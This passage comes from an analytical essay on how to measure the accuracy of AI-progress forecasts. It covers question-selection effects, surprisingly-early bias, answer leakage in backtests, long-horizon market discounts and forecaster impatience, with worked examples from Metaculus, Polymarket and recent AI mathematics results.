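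The pattern from the tournament did not hold outside benchmarks. The survey's median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Forecasters had slightly overestimated the tournament's economic indicators, but this forecast was too low by almost half. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. Grouping both questions under "real-world impact" would therefore average errors in opposite directions. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on these questions partly because they had less high-quality data to extrapolate from.

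### Are questions about trends easy?

If a lack of data makes forecasting harder, the preference for published series should make platforms' accuracy figures look better, since anyone can extend the trend in past values. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that extended the current trend or one that predicted no change. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The forecasters' median also failed to beat the trend rule.

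CSET got a different result on its forecasting site, Foretell. CSET's *Crowd outperforms projections from historical data in early results* covers 16 resolved questions about quantities with a historical record. For each question, CSET made a statistical projection with a 95% confidence interval, then divided the crowd's error and the projection's error by the width of that interval. For US-China trade in 2020, for example, the projection was $635 billion, with an interval $151 billion wide. The crowd's mean forecast was $510 billion and the actual figure was $560 billion, so the crowd's error was 50/151 = 0.33 and the projection's was 75/151 = 0.50.

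Across all 16 questions, the crowd's average error was 0.34 and the projection's was 0.56. The crowd did better on eight questions and worse on three, with five near ties. Some of its largest misses were on questions about AI. It expected US Defense Department AI spending to rise above the projection, but spending fell below it. It also expected funding for facial recognition companies to stay on trend, but that funding dropped sharply.

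CSET's results also show that these series often departed from their trends. On 12 of the 16 questions, the outcome missed the projection by at least 30% of the interval's size. If the projections had been calibrated, with normally distributed errors, about four would have missed by that much. Sixteen questions is a small sample, and 2020 was an unusual year, including for trade. Still, historical data did not make the answers easy to predict.

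Early AI questions on Metaculus were hard too. Dillon's 2021 sample included 16 resolved numeric questions, and the true value fell in the middle half of the forecast distribution on only two. With calibrated forecasts, that would have happened on about eight, and the chance of two or fewer would be around 0.2% if the questions were independent. The forecasters were far too confident, but this sample, too, shows no overall bias, since progress was faster than forecast on eight questions and slower on the other eight.

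Both questions that landed in the middle half were about the number of papers on a topic, which tends to grow steadily. Both came in slightly below the forecast, which fits the tournament's finding that forecasters overestimated publications. Forecasts of such a series can be within about 10% and still consistently err in one direction. The harder questions depended on more than a technical trend. The number of supercomputers passing a threshold on the Graph500 benchmark depended on how many machines could pass it and whether their owners kept submitting results. On another question, cryptocurrency mining raised the price of graphics chips, which put the answer far outside expectations.

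The best check is to score a simple trend extrapolation on the same questions. If the extrapolation and the crowd forecast both score well, the questions were easy. If only the crowd forecast scores well, the forecasters knew something that wasn't in the historical data.

### Choosing questions because they are uncertain

Writers also look for questions with uncertain answers, which pushes scores the other way. Suppose a benchmark's year-end score will be normally distributed around 60, with a standard deviation of 10, and forecasters know this. If the question asks whether the score will pass 60, the probability is 50% and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If it asks about 80, the probability is 2.3% and the expected Brier score is 0.022. The forecasters know the same amount in each case, but the writer's choice of threshold changes their expected score by a factor of eleven.

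Metaculus has deliberately made this kind of change in its contests for forecasting bots. For the last quarter of 2024, its staff chose more questions that seemed uncertain. The best bot had a Baseline score of 29, down from 62 for the combined forecast of the top nine bots in the previous quarter. Metaculus attributed the drop to harder questions because it believed the bots had become more skilled.

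Human editors rarely leave a complete record of how they choose questions, but an automated system can. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) includes the full instructions for a system built by the company FutureSearch. AI agents turned 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, into 14,073 draft questions for the last months of 2025. Other agents then judged each draft. The system kept a question only if these agents gave it the top rating, "great", for both overall quality and clarity, and were more than 95% confident that another agent could resolve it. After the system removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about 11% of the drafts.

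Under the instructions, the agent should write questions whose answers are uncertain, which many human question writers also prefer. A reasonable forecast should be between 5% and 95%, and ideally between 30% and 70%. For a numeric question, the agent should pick the threshold with the most uncertainty. Two good forecasters should be able to disagree by 20 percentage points. There must also be a source that will settle the question by the end of the year, so the agent should not ask whether AI investment will pass some figure in a consultancy report that may never appear.

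The questions were easier than the agents intended. If every question had a true probability between 30% and 70%, even a perfect forecaster would expect a Brier score of at least 0.21, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134. Part of the difference may come from timing, since the system wrote the questions around the start of October and gathered evidence for the forecasts about three weeks later. Some questions also looked more uncertain than they were. When the question was whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, the answer was almost always No, because governments and bodies such as the EU usually take longer than that.

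Knowing this pattern can improve a forecaster's score a lot. Suppose a tenth of the questions are of this type and all resolve No. Someone who gives each a 40% chance scores 0.16 on them, while someone who gives each 5% scores 0.0025. The difference improves the overall average by 0.016, which is about the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 in the study. A better score on such a set could reflect one useful rule about bureaucracies rather than better general judgement.

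Overall, 29.1% of the questions resolved Yes, while the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%. The models may have given announced plans too much weight, as the question writers did.

Bosse and colleagues sorted the questions into 12 subject groups, including regulation, hurricanes and the Gaza war, but none was about AI, so none of this gives an accuracy figure for questions about AI. Applying the same instructions to AI news might produce many questions about planned model releases, and companies may keep to their schedules better or worse than governments do.

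Researchers could measure the effect of the system's filter, because one of its agents gave a probability for every draft, including the 12,574 questions that didn't make the final set. They could draw 200 of these questions at random, look up the answers and compare those forecasts' Brier score with that of the questions that passed. An expert needed about 13 minutes on average to resolve one of the finished questions, so this would take around 43 hours, or longer if the rejected drafts are vaguer. Some would have no clear answer, and the comparison would have to leave those out.

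## Removing the bias from events that happened before their deadline

Many questions about AI milestones ask whether something will happen by a deadline. The event can happen on any day before then, so it is a time-varying event, unlike an election or a year-end benchmark score. A Yes can arrive years early, but a No usually has to wait for the deadline. Resolved questions with distant deadlines are therefore mostly about milestones that came early, while similar milestones that haven't happened yet stay out of the record. Lehmann calls the resulting distortion surprisingly-early bias. (The name is a little misleading, since it also covers events that everyone expected to happen early.)

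### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 independent events each have a 20% chance of happening within ten years, at a constant rate, and forecasters correctly say 20% for each. The chance that a given event has happened after t years is

1 − 0.8^(t/10).

After two years, about 44 of the 1,000 events (4.4%) have happened. Their questions resolve Yes, and each scores (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The other 956 questions are still open. Scoring only the resolved questions gives an average of 0.64, although the forecasts were perfect and their expected score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

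| Time since opening | Resolved Yes | Resolved No | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 44 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 5 years | 106 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Just before the deadline | 200 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Just after the deadline | 200 | 800 | 0.16 |

Before the deadline, neither collecting more data nor counting the open questions as No removes the bias. After two years, counting them as No would give an average score of 0.066, which is better than a perfect forecaster should expect. The 20% forecasts would also look far too high, because only 4.4% of the events had happened by then.

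A real platform's record mixes early answers with answers that arrived on time. Suppose the record also holds 400 questions of the same kind whose deadlines have passed, 80 of which resolved Yes. Adding the 44 early answers to these 400 raises the apparent share of events that happened from 20% to 28%, and the average score from 0.16 to 0.208.

The effect on the Brier score depends on how likely the events were. An early Yes on a forecast of p scores (1 − p)², while the expected score is p(1 − p). The difference is

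(1 − p)² − p(1 − p) = (1 − p)(1 − 2p).

This is positive if p is below 50% and negative if it is above. Early answers therefore make forecasters look worse on unlikely events and better on likely ones. In both cases the forecasts look too low, because every early answer is a Yes.

The bias reverses for questions that can resolve early only as No, such as whether today's record on some benchmark will still stand in ten years. Suppose 1,000 records each have a 20% chance of lasting that long, and again fall at a constant rate. After two years, about 275 have fallen. Those questions all resolve No, so a correct forecast of 20% looks too high. Each forecast scores 0.04, better than the 0.16 expected across all 1,000.

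### How much difference it makes

To demonstrate the bias, Lehmann simulated 100,000 events with random timing and deadlines. An imaginary forecaster knew the exact probability that each event would happen by its deadline. Lehmann checked this forecaster's calibration at ten evenly spaced moments. At the first nine, the forecasts looked too low when judged on the events that had resolved so far. At the tenth, when every deadline had passed, the forecasts matched the frequencies almost exactly.

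Lehmann then looked for the same effect in the 2,018 binary questions that Metaculus had resolved by August 2024, which had 435,259 forecasts from 12,795 people. Of these questions, 35 had deadlines after August 2024. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. For a given forecast, events happened 1.47 percentage points more often with those 35 questions included than without them.

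The difference could only go in this direction, because all 35 events had happened. It is close to the largest one would expect from so few questions, since 35 extra Yes answers among 2,018 can raise the overall frequency of Yes by at most 1.7 points if each question counts once. An analyst who downloads every resolved question has to correct for the bias, as Metaculus does in its public track record.

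The bias is much larger in a set made up mostly of distant milestones, such as the date questions in Dillon's 2021 study.

### The 41 date questions

Besides its binary and numeric questions, Dillon's sample had 41 that asked when some AI development would happen, of which only seven had resolved. In six of those, the development came earlier than forecast, and in five it came before the 25th percentile of the crowd's distribution. This looks like strong evidence that forecasters underestimated AI progress.

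Dillon didn't trust this result, because most of the 41 questions concerned events many years away, so the ones that had already resolved were bound to be those where the event came early. Dillon therefore used all 41 questions and checked the probability the crowd had given each event of happening by the time of the study.

| Crowd's probability that it would have happened | Questions | Happened |
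|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |

On the 11 questions in the last three rows, the crowd's probabilities imply between 5.75 and 8.5 events, but four happened. On this count, the forecasters seem to have expected too much progress. The result reversed because the second count includes late developments, among them three of the five that the crowd had thought at least 75% likely.

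The second result is weak. If the true probabilities were at the bottom of each range and the events were independent, four or fewer of the 11 would happen about 20% of the time. With probabilities in the middle of each range, that falls to about 3%. One of the three late developments may also have happened without anyone resolving the question, which would make the total five. The 30 questions in the top row don't help much, because Dillon had only the quartiles of each forecast. Three events out of 30 is about what we would expect if the crowd's average probability was 10%, but too many if it was 2%.

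Even so, Dillon's method was the right one. It needs no more questions to resolve, only the forecasts on those that haven't.

### Tests on past questions

Researchers who build AI forecasting systems often test them on questions that have already resolved, to avoid waiting for new ones to resolve. The same selection then has the opposite effect, because a system can infer some of the answers from how the researchers chose the questions.

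Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026. If someone includes the question in a 2025 test and says the answer is known, the answer must be No. They also imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. The traveller can grade the forecast only if the answer is Yes.

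They looked for such questions in published test sets. In one set, whose questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, at least 3.8% had resolved early, so no forecasting was needed. In another, whose questions had all resolved by August 2024, at least 10% had resolved early.

These shares could matter a lot when two systems have similar scores. Suppose an honest forecast on each of these questions would be 20% and the answer is Yes. A system that works out the answer scores 0 rather than 0.64, which improves its overall average by 0.024 in the first set and 0.064 in the second. But the shares only measure how often a system could work out the answer this way, and it may not do so. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude gave a 0.05% chance that someone would prove this famous conjecture about prime numbers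 within a 40-day window, although Claude had just helped to prove it. When Claude reviewed its mistakes, it identified the biggest as not treating the question as a hint that the proof might already exist.

Test questions written after the fact from news reports also give away their answers, because newspapers report what happened far more often than what didn't. Paleka and colleagues found a question, which nobody would have asked in advance, about whether someone would discover a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. They estimated that over 90% of the questions in the same dataset were similarly specific, although they call this judgement subjective. Simple classifiers got more than 80% of the dataset's binary questions right. Its creators had tried to balance it by altering questions slightly to reverse their answers, but the altered questions were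 still too specific.

For questions from forecasting platforms, Paleka and colleagues recommend using only those where the tester could have verified any possible answer by the time of the test. The Queen Elizabeth question would be excluded from a 2025 test because the tester could not yet have verified a Yes.

### AI proofs and distant deadlines

In late 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that many forecasters had expected to remain unsolved for years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that OpenAI had settled a question about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in September. That question and the Riemann hypothesis were two of the six Millennium Prize Problems still unsolved. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with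 Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified the proof by computer the next day.

Several forecasting questions on these problems had deadlines after 2026:

- isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) stood at 38% on Metaculus in November 2025. Its scheduled resolution date is the end of 2034.
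- *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, on the play-money market Manifold, stood at 31% in July 2025.
- Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* stood at 58% in January 2025, whether the solver was human or AI.
- Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median of 339 experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the problems by 2040.
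- Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true*, which applies only if someone proves it by 2100, stood at 92%.

If all five questions resolve Yes, their Brier scores will be 0.38, 0.48, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.006. The average of 0.24 is almost as bad as the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, but it is misleading for two reasons. None of the deadlines has passed, so there would be no scores yet if the problems were still open. A single proof can also settle the first four questions, so they are evidence of only one surprise.

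Some similar questions may stay open despite the proofs. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) and Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* both require publication in a peer-reviewed journal, and Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of code. People also disagree about whether OpenAI solved the right problem. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that its proof seems eligible for the prize, but only through a disputed loophole.

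To find out whether forecasters really underestimated AI, an analyst has to ask what they expected by late 2026 across all six problems. In November 2025 another Metaculus question, on when someone would next solve a Millennium Prize Problem, had a median of September 2031 and a 25th percentile of October 2028. At a constant rate, a 25% chance by October 2028 means roughly 10% within the first year. Events with a 10% chance happen fairly often, so the Navier-Stokes result alone is weak evidence against the forecasters. (It would be weaker still against the 58% forecast, which was about the same event on the same site.)

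The forecast for the Riemann hypothesis strengthens the case. The median date for its solution was December 2059, which implies about a 2% chance per year at a constant rate. If each of the six problems had that chance, forecasters should have expected 0.12 solutions within a year, and there were at least two. If the problems were independent, the probability of two or more solutions would be about 0.6%. The true probability is higher because a better AI mathematician makes progress on all six more likely. The median is also based on only 21 people's forecasts. But this calculation includes the unsolved problems, so surprisingly-early bias can't explain the result.

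According to Mowshowitz, Metaculus forecasters expected a solution to the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s as recently as July 2026, and in 2035 just before a proof was announced. Mowshowitz points out that many people don't update their forecasts, so forecasters probably expected a solution somewhat earlier than 2035, but still long after 2026.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that selection is a weaker explanation for the Riemann hypothesis than for the earlier results, because people had been naming it for decades as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. In the earlier results, AI might have been solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. Naming a problem in advance prevents this kind of selection, as long as one also counts the other problems people named, which are easy to forget. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis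 fallen?*, had planned to cite a 2019 blog post as an early example of someone naming the hypothesis, but found on checking that the post was about P versus NP, which is still open.

Working from a complete list of attempts is safer than working from memory. In October 2026 OpenAI announced results on 372 open problems, but *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that it had given its model about 4,000. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 5.9% of the 4,000. A forecaster who had given each of the 4,000 a 6% chance of being solved would have been almost exactly right overall, but would have a Brier score of 0.88 if scored only on the solved problems.

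*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides the best evidence that progress was truly unexpected. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, whether or not they have been solved. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The earlier trend would have predicted less than one. The list also includes the 68 unsolved problems, so the jump isn't an artefact of looking only at successes. However, nobody had recorded forecasts for all 100, so we can't use the list to measure how far off Metaculus forecasters would have been.

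### Waiting for the deadline

The remedy is to score a question only once its scheduled resolution date has passed, even if the answer was known years earlier. Whether a question counts then depends on a date set in advance, not on how it came out. Lehmann's simulation shows that this removes the bias completely when every outcome is known by the deadline. The bias comes back if administrators record Yes answers promptly but leave questions whose answer is No unresolved.

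A question's terms sometimes leave that date unclear. Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* gives the end of 2028 in its title, but trading closes at the end of 2027. An analyst who isn't sure should use the later date, because by then the answer would certainly be known, whether it is yes or no.

In 2024, the rule removed fewer than 2% of the resolved questions on Metaculus as a whole. It affects AI milestones far more. None of the five forecasts on mathematics listed above can count before 2028, and three have to wait until 2035 or later. The wait can be impractically long, as with Metaculus' *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021), which has a median of 2047 and a scheduled resolution date in September 2311. The questions that can be scored soon are mostly those with short deadlines.

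Lehmann therefore recommends asking for a probability distribution over dates instead of a single probability by a deadline. An analyst can then choose any date and read off the forecast probability that the event would happen by then. In the example with 1,000 events, the analyst could score the forecasts after two years instead of waiting another eight. Forecasters would have given each event a 4.4% chance of happening by then. About 44 events happen and 956 don't, so the forecasts look calibrated, and the average Brier score is 0.044 × 0.956 = 0.042, which is what a perfect forecaster should expect.

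The logarithmic score can also use exact dates. Let f(t) be the forecast density at time t, F(t) the probability that the event happens by t, and c the date of the check. The forecast scores ln f(t) if the event happened at time t, and ln(1 − F(c)) if it hasn't happened by c. The analyst should fix c in advance, for example at the end of each year, because choosing the day after a famous proof would bring back the selection bias.

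Using distributions removes this bias from the analysis, but not any bias in the forecasts themselves. Lehmann notes that forecasters who want points soon may exaggerate the chance of an early event.

Many existing forecasts give only one deadline, so Lehmann suggests estimating the probabilities for earlier years by assuming, for example, a constant yearly risk. Lehmann's example is a 2008 US Geological Survey forecast of earthquakes in California over the next 30 years, which otherwise couldn't be scored until 2038.

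The expert panel's forecasts show how rough that assumption can be. The Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* lists 2027, 2030 and 2040 as the dates in the panel's question on Millennium Prize Problems. An analyst who had only the 60% forecast for 2040 and assumed a constant risk from late 2025 would infer chances of about 12% by the end of 2027 and 27% by the end of 2030. The panel gave 10% and 20%, so it expected the yearly risk to rise.

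Even a question about dates can lack the probability an analyst needs. The Metaculus question that requires an independent AI and a peer-reviewed journal has a range that starts in 2030. In August 2025 its forecasters put 26.8% on all dates before 2030, and an analyst can't tell from the forecast how much of that was for 2026.

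## Testing whether short-horizon accuracy carries over to long horizons

If an analyst waits for each question's deadline before scoring it, the first results come from questions with short horizons. Most people who consult AI forecasts care about the next five or ten years, so they need to know whether accuracy over a few months carries over to forecasts that far ahead.

### How short the scored record is

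Suppose a platform opens 20 three-month questions and 20 ten-year questions every year. After eight years it can score 155 three-month questions and no ten-year ones. After twelve years it can score 235 three-month questions and 40 ten-year ones, so ten-year questions make up half of the questions it has asked but about 15% of those it can score.

Real records of AI forecasts are also short. In Dillon's 2021 study of AI questions on Metaculus, all the resolved binary questions ran for less than a year, and the median was 77 days. Median forecasts on the 41 questions about AI developments implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. The 25th-percentile forecasts implied 13.7, and chance could easily explain the difference between that and 11. So the study is weak evidence that forecasters slightly overestimated how many developments would happen over two or three months, and it doesn't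 measure their errors over ten years.

Two later sets of AI forecasts have longer horizons, but both are small. Respondents to the 2025 AI Digest survey forecast 11 to 13 months ahead, and the outcomes of the four AI benchmark questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were known about three years after people made their forecasts.

Forecasting records that cover all topics also consist mostly of short-horizon forecasts. In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) analyzed 215,581 Metaculus forecasts with a median horizon of 118 days and a mean of 227. Only 2% to 3% of them were about AI. In a discussion of *Exploring Metaculus’ community predictions*, Grilo counted only eight questions on any topic that had a forecast to score five years before they resolved.

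### Why distant questions can look easier

The obvious test, comparing scores on short-horizon and long-horizon questions, is confounded because people ask different things about the next quarter than about the next decade, and the base rates differ too.

Suppose each event in a set of three-month questions has a 40% chance of happening, and forecasters say 40%. Their expected Brier score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Each event in a set of three-year questions has a 10% chance, but forecasters say 30%. Their expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2² = 0.13. The three-year forecasts get the better score even though they are three times the true probability.

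Something similar may have happened on PredictionBook, where hobbyists record forecasts on any topic and judge the outcomes themselves. Dillon (2021), in *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, grouped 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts by the time left until the question resolved. The last column below comes from straight lines Dillon fitted to forecasts by the more active users.

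| Time to resolution | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected score if calibrated | How often events given 50% happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 | 45% |
| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 35% |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 36% |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 | 32% |

The Brier score improves by 0.022 from the first row to the last. But forecasters gave more extreme probabilities on distant questions, which alone would lower a calibrated forecaster's expected score by 0.020. Their 50% forecasts also became less well calibrated.

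Dillon found that Brier scores on Metaculus got worse at longer horizons, unlike on PredictionBook. Across 798 resolved binary questions, the Community Prediction averaged 0.151 with less than a year to go, 0.167 at one to two years and 0.169 beyond that. On both sites, events happened less often than forecasters expected, especially at long range.

Some of that bias may come from how Dillon measured time. A question counts as short-range if the event happens early and long-range if it never happens. As Hoga and Lehmann point out, grouping questions this way makes even perfect forecasts look miscalibrated within each group. PredictionBook also records when each answer was originally due, so someone could repeat the comparison using those dates.

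### Following one question towards its deadline

Comparing early and late forecasts on the same question avoids comparing questions on different subjects. The blogger niplav made both comparisons in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, again measuring time to the actual resolution. The data covered 557 questions from Metaculus and 13,356 from PredictionBook.

| | Metaculus | PredictionBook |
|---|---|---|
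| Between questions: correlation of length with Brier score | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Within questions: change in Brier score per extra day | +0.003 | +0.0025 |

Questions that ran longer had slightly better scores on PredictionBook, while on Metaculus the correlation between question length and score was indistinguishable from zero. But on a given question, forecasts made further from the resolution were generally worse on both sites. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The within-question result for PredictionBook uses only questions with at least ten forecasts.

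The daily figures are no use for predicting accuracy years ahead. Extended to a year, niplav's line for Metaculus gives an average Brier score of 1.15, which is worse than the score of 1 for being certain and wrong every time. niplav suspects that a straight line is the wrong shape for probabilities. Another likely cause is that questions lasting a few days have much steeper slopes than the rest. A score that goes from 0.25 to 0 over ten days changes by 0.025 a day, while one that does so over two years changes by 0.0003. The average, about 0.013, is too low for the first question and far too high for the second.

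niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than chance. Two curves that fitted the Metaculus forecasts about equally well gave answers of 3.6 years and 75 days.

Forecasters' scores on a single question can improve even when they have learned little. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening within ten years, at a constant rate. A forecaster who knows only this expects a Brier score of 0.16 at the start. If all they learn over the next nine years is that the event hasn't happened, the remaining chance is 2.2% and their expected score falls to 0.02.

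A fairer test would use questions about the same subject, asked on the same day, with different deadlines. For example, a platform could ask whether a benchmark record will pass some threshold within three months, one year and three years, with a higher threshold for each later deadline so that the initial forecasts are all close to 50%. The base rates would then be similar, and differences in score would mostly reflect how far ahead the forecasts looked.

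### What the AI Progress Tournament tested

Prieto ran the most direct test on AI questions, using the 69 AI Progress Tournament questions that had resolved by June 2023. Prieto regressed the log score of the final forecast on the time between a question's close and its resolution. The 95% confidence interval for the effect ran from −0.002 to 0.002, and controlling for question category didn't change this.

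That narrow interval still allows for large effects. Prieto doesn't give the unit of time, but an interval this narrow from 69 questions makes sense only if the unit is days. An effect of −0.002 a day is −0.73 a year. The tournament's average log score was 0.701, so the data can't rule out that one extra year eliminates the forecasters' advantage over a flat distribution.

The test also covered a short span. Prieto describes it as a comparison between less than a year and about two years, although some of the tournament's questions were about outcomes more than six years away. Those couldn't have resolved by June 2023 unless the answer came early. Because Prieto measured the horizon from when a question closed, a question that stayed open for two years and resolved a day after closing had a horizon of one day. This is right for the final forecast, but the regression doesn't use the forecasts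 people made two years earlier.

### Long-dated prices in prediction markets

Traders in prediction markets have another reason to behave differently over long horizons, because they can't use their money elsewhere while they hold a position. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) explains that traders with better uses for their money stay out of markets that resolve far in the future, which reduces trading and biases prices.

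*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes a Polymarket question on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, traders could buy No for about 96 cents, which implies a 4% chance of his return if read as a probability. Even a trader who was certain of No had little reason to bid the price higher, because the trade would have earned only 4.2% for locking up money for most of a year.

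Over ten years the effect could be much larger. If traders want a return of 4% a year, a No share that is certain to pay a dollar in ten years is worth 1/1.04¹⁰ = 68 cents today. Yes would then trade at 32 cents, which would look like a serious forecast on a ten-year AI question even though nobody thought the event could happen.

Nearly certain contracts on Polymarket tend to trade further below a dollar when settlement is further away. Gebele and Matthes estimate that accounting for the time to settlement removes 48% to 88% of this pattern. Their estimate may be too high because they excluded markets where a nearly certain price later reversed sharply, and in those markets traders were right to have doubts. Some platforms now pay interest on long positions, which should reduce the discount.

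*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* measures calibration at different time horizons on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange. It uses a slope that equals 1 when prices are calibrated and exceeds 1 when they are too close to 50%. The average slope rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead. With a slope of 1.32 and no other bias, a price of 70 cents means about a 75% chance, and a price of 10 cents means about a 5% chance.

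How calibration changes with the time left depends on the subject. Sports prices were close to calibrated within two days of the end, with slopes between 0.90 and 1.10, but their slope was 1.74 more than a month out. Entertainment prices were better calibrated more than a month out (0.96) than in the last hour (0.81). There is no separate category for AI, so a reader can't use these figures to work out how to adjust the price of an AI question long before it ends.

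### Impatient forecasters

Metaculus users forecast mostly for points and reputation, which they have to wait for. When a question asks whether an event will happen by a deadline, a Yes forecast can earn points as soon as the event happens, while a No forecast usually earns them only at the deadline. Hoga and Lehmann argue that this leads impatient forecasters to overstate the chance of such events.

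They sorted Metaculus' resolved binary questions by hand. Of these, 775 concerned fixed-date events, such as an election, and 798 concerned time-varying events, which could happen early but could be ruled out only at the deadline. They excluded questions with deadlines after August 2024 to avoid surprisingly-early bias. When forecasters said 25%, fixed-date events happened 23.2% of the time and time-varying events 17.1%.

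Hoga and Lehmann explain the incentive with a best-of-three contest in which one player has already won the first game. That player can win the series in the second game or the third, but can lose it only in the third. Let b be the probability that the player wins the series, and q the probability of winning it in the second game. The forecaster states a probability G and receives a Brier score as soon as the series ends. An impatient forecaster gives a score after the second game 1 + r times the weight of one after the third. The expected weighted score is

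(b + rq)(1 − G)² + (1 − b)G².

Lower is better, so the forecaster chooses the G at which the derivative is zero:

(b + rq)(1 − G) = (1 − b)G

G = (b + rq) / (1 + rq).

This is higher than b whenever r and q are both positive. If b is 20%, q is 10% and r is 0.5, the best forecast to state is 0.25/1.05 = 23.8%. The logarithmic score gives the same formula.

Impatience distorts forecasts more over longer periods. Suppose an event is certain to happen within ten years and is equally likely at any moment, so the true median is five years away. Under Hoga and Lehmann's formula for date forecasts, a forecaster who discounts future rewards by 10% a year does best by stating a median of 3.8 years. If the same event had to happen within three months, the same forecaster would shift the median by only about seven hours. A forecaster whose three-month forecasts are nearly honest could therefore still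 give a ten-year forecast that is more than a year too early.

Differences in subject could also produce the gap between 23.2% and 17.1%. Elections made up 25% of forecasts on fixed-date events but only 3% of those on time-varying events. Hoga and Lehmann therefore used 80 topics and tags to estimate how likely each question was to concern a time-varying event, then weighted each forecast by the inverse of the estimated probability of its question's event type. If questions with a given mix of topics have an estimated 80% chance of concerning a time-varying event, each forecast on a time-varying event counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each forecast on a fixed-date event counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. This weighting gives both groups roughly the same mix of topics.

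Different people might also choose different kinds of questions, so Hoga and Lehmann compared each forecaster's results on the two kinds of events. They averaged the differences across the 202 people who had forecast many of both.

The gap remained after both adjustments. For events with a 30% chance, the fitted forecasts were 32.9% for fixed-date events and 36.4% for time-varying events. For events with a 70% chance, they were about 70% and 79%. This miscalibration added only 0.011 to the average Brier score for time-varying events and 0.002 for fixed-date events.

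### Impatience or optimism?

There is good evidence for a gap, but weaker evidence that impatience causes it. Forecasters may simply expect change too soon. Dillon suggests another possible cause: people neglect base rates and hesitate to give a low probability to something that sounds plausible.

For impatience alone to turn a true chance of 17.1% into a forecast of 25%, rq in the formula would have to be about 0.105. Even if the event could happen only in the first period, so that q was 17.1%, r would have to be 0.62. Forecasters would then care 62% more about points now than about points at the end, although half the forecasts had less than four months to run. Impatience doesn't have to explain the whole gap, since forecasts on fixed-date events were also slightly too high, but this still seems like a lot of impatience for people who forecast as a hobby.

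Hoga and Lehmann tested their explanation on 197 questions that could resolve early only as No, such as whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup. Impatient forecasters should give probabilities that are too low on these questions. The forecasts were too low on average, though the pattern was less clear. Most of the questions were about sports or other competitions.

This is good evidence against a simple bias towards Yes. It is weaker evidence against optimism about progress, because someone who expects AI records to fall sooner than they do will also underestimate the chance that today's record will last. The sports questions avoid this problem, since a team's elimination isn't progress, but they are very different from questions about AI.

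Another check compares people's first and last forecasts on each question. Impatience should distort the first forecasts more because the wait is longer. The difference in slope between the two kinds of events was larger for first forecasts (0.124) than for last forecasts (0.115), as expected, but the change is well within the margin of error.

Whatever its cause, a bias of this size could explain part of the 2021 AI result. If forecasters on those 41 questions were as biased as Hoga and Lehmann's forecasters were on time-varying events, about 14.7 developments should have occurred, rather than the 17.5 their forecasts implied. Only 11 did, but if the questions were independent, a shortfall that large from 14.7 would happen by chance more than one time in ten.

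### A scoring rule that rewards high early forecasts

Some scoring rules encourage exaggeration even from perfectly patient forecasters. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found this in the rule used by Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and by CSET's Foretell. The rule averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores up to the day the question resolved, so a year-long question that resolved after two weeks counted as much as one that ran the full year.

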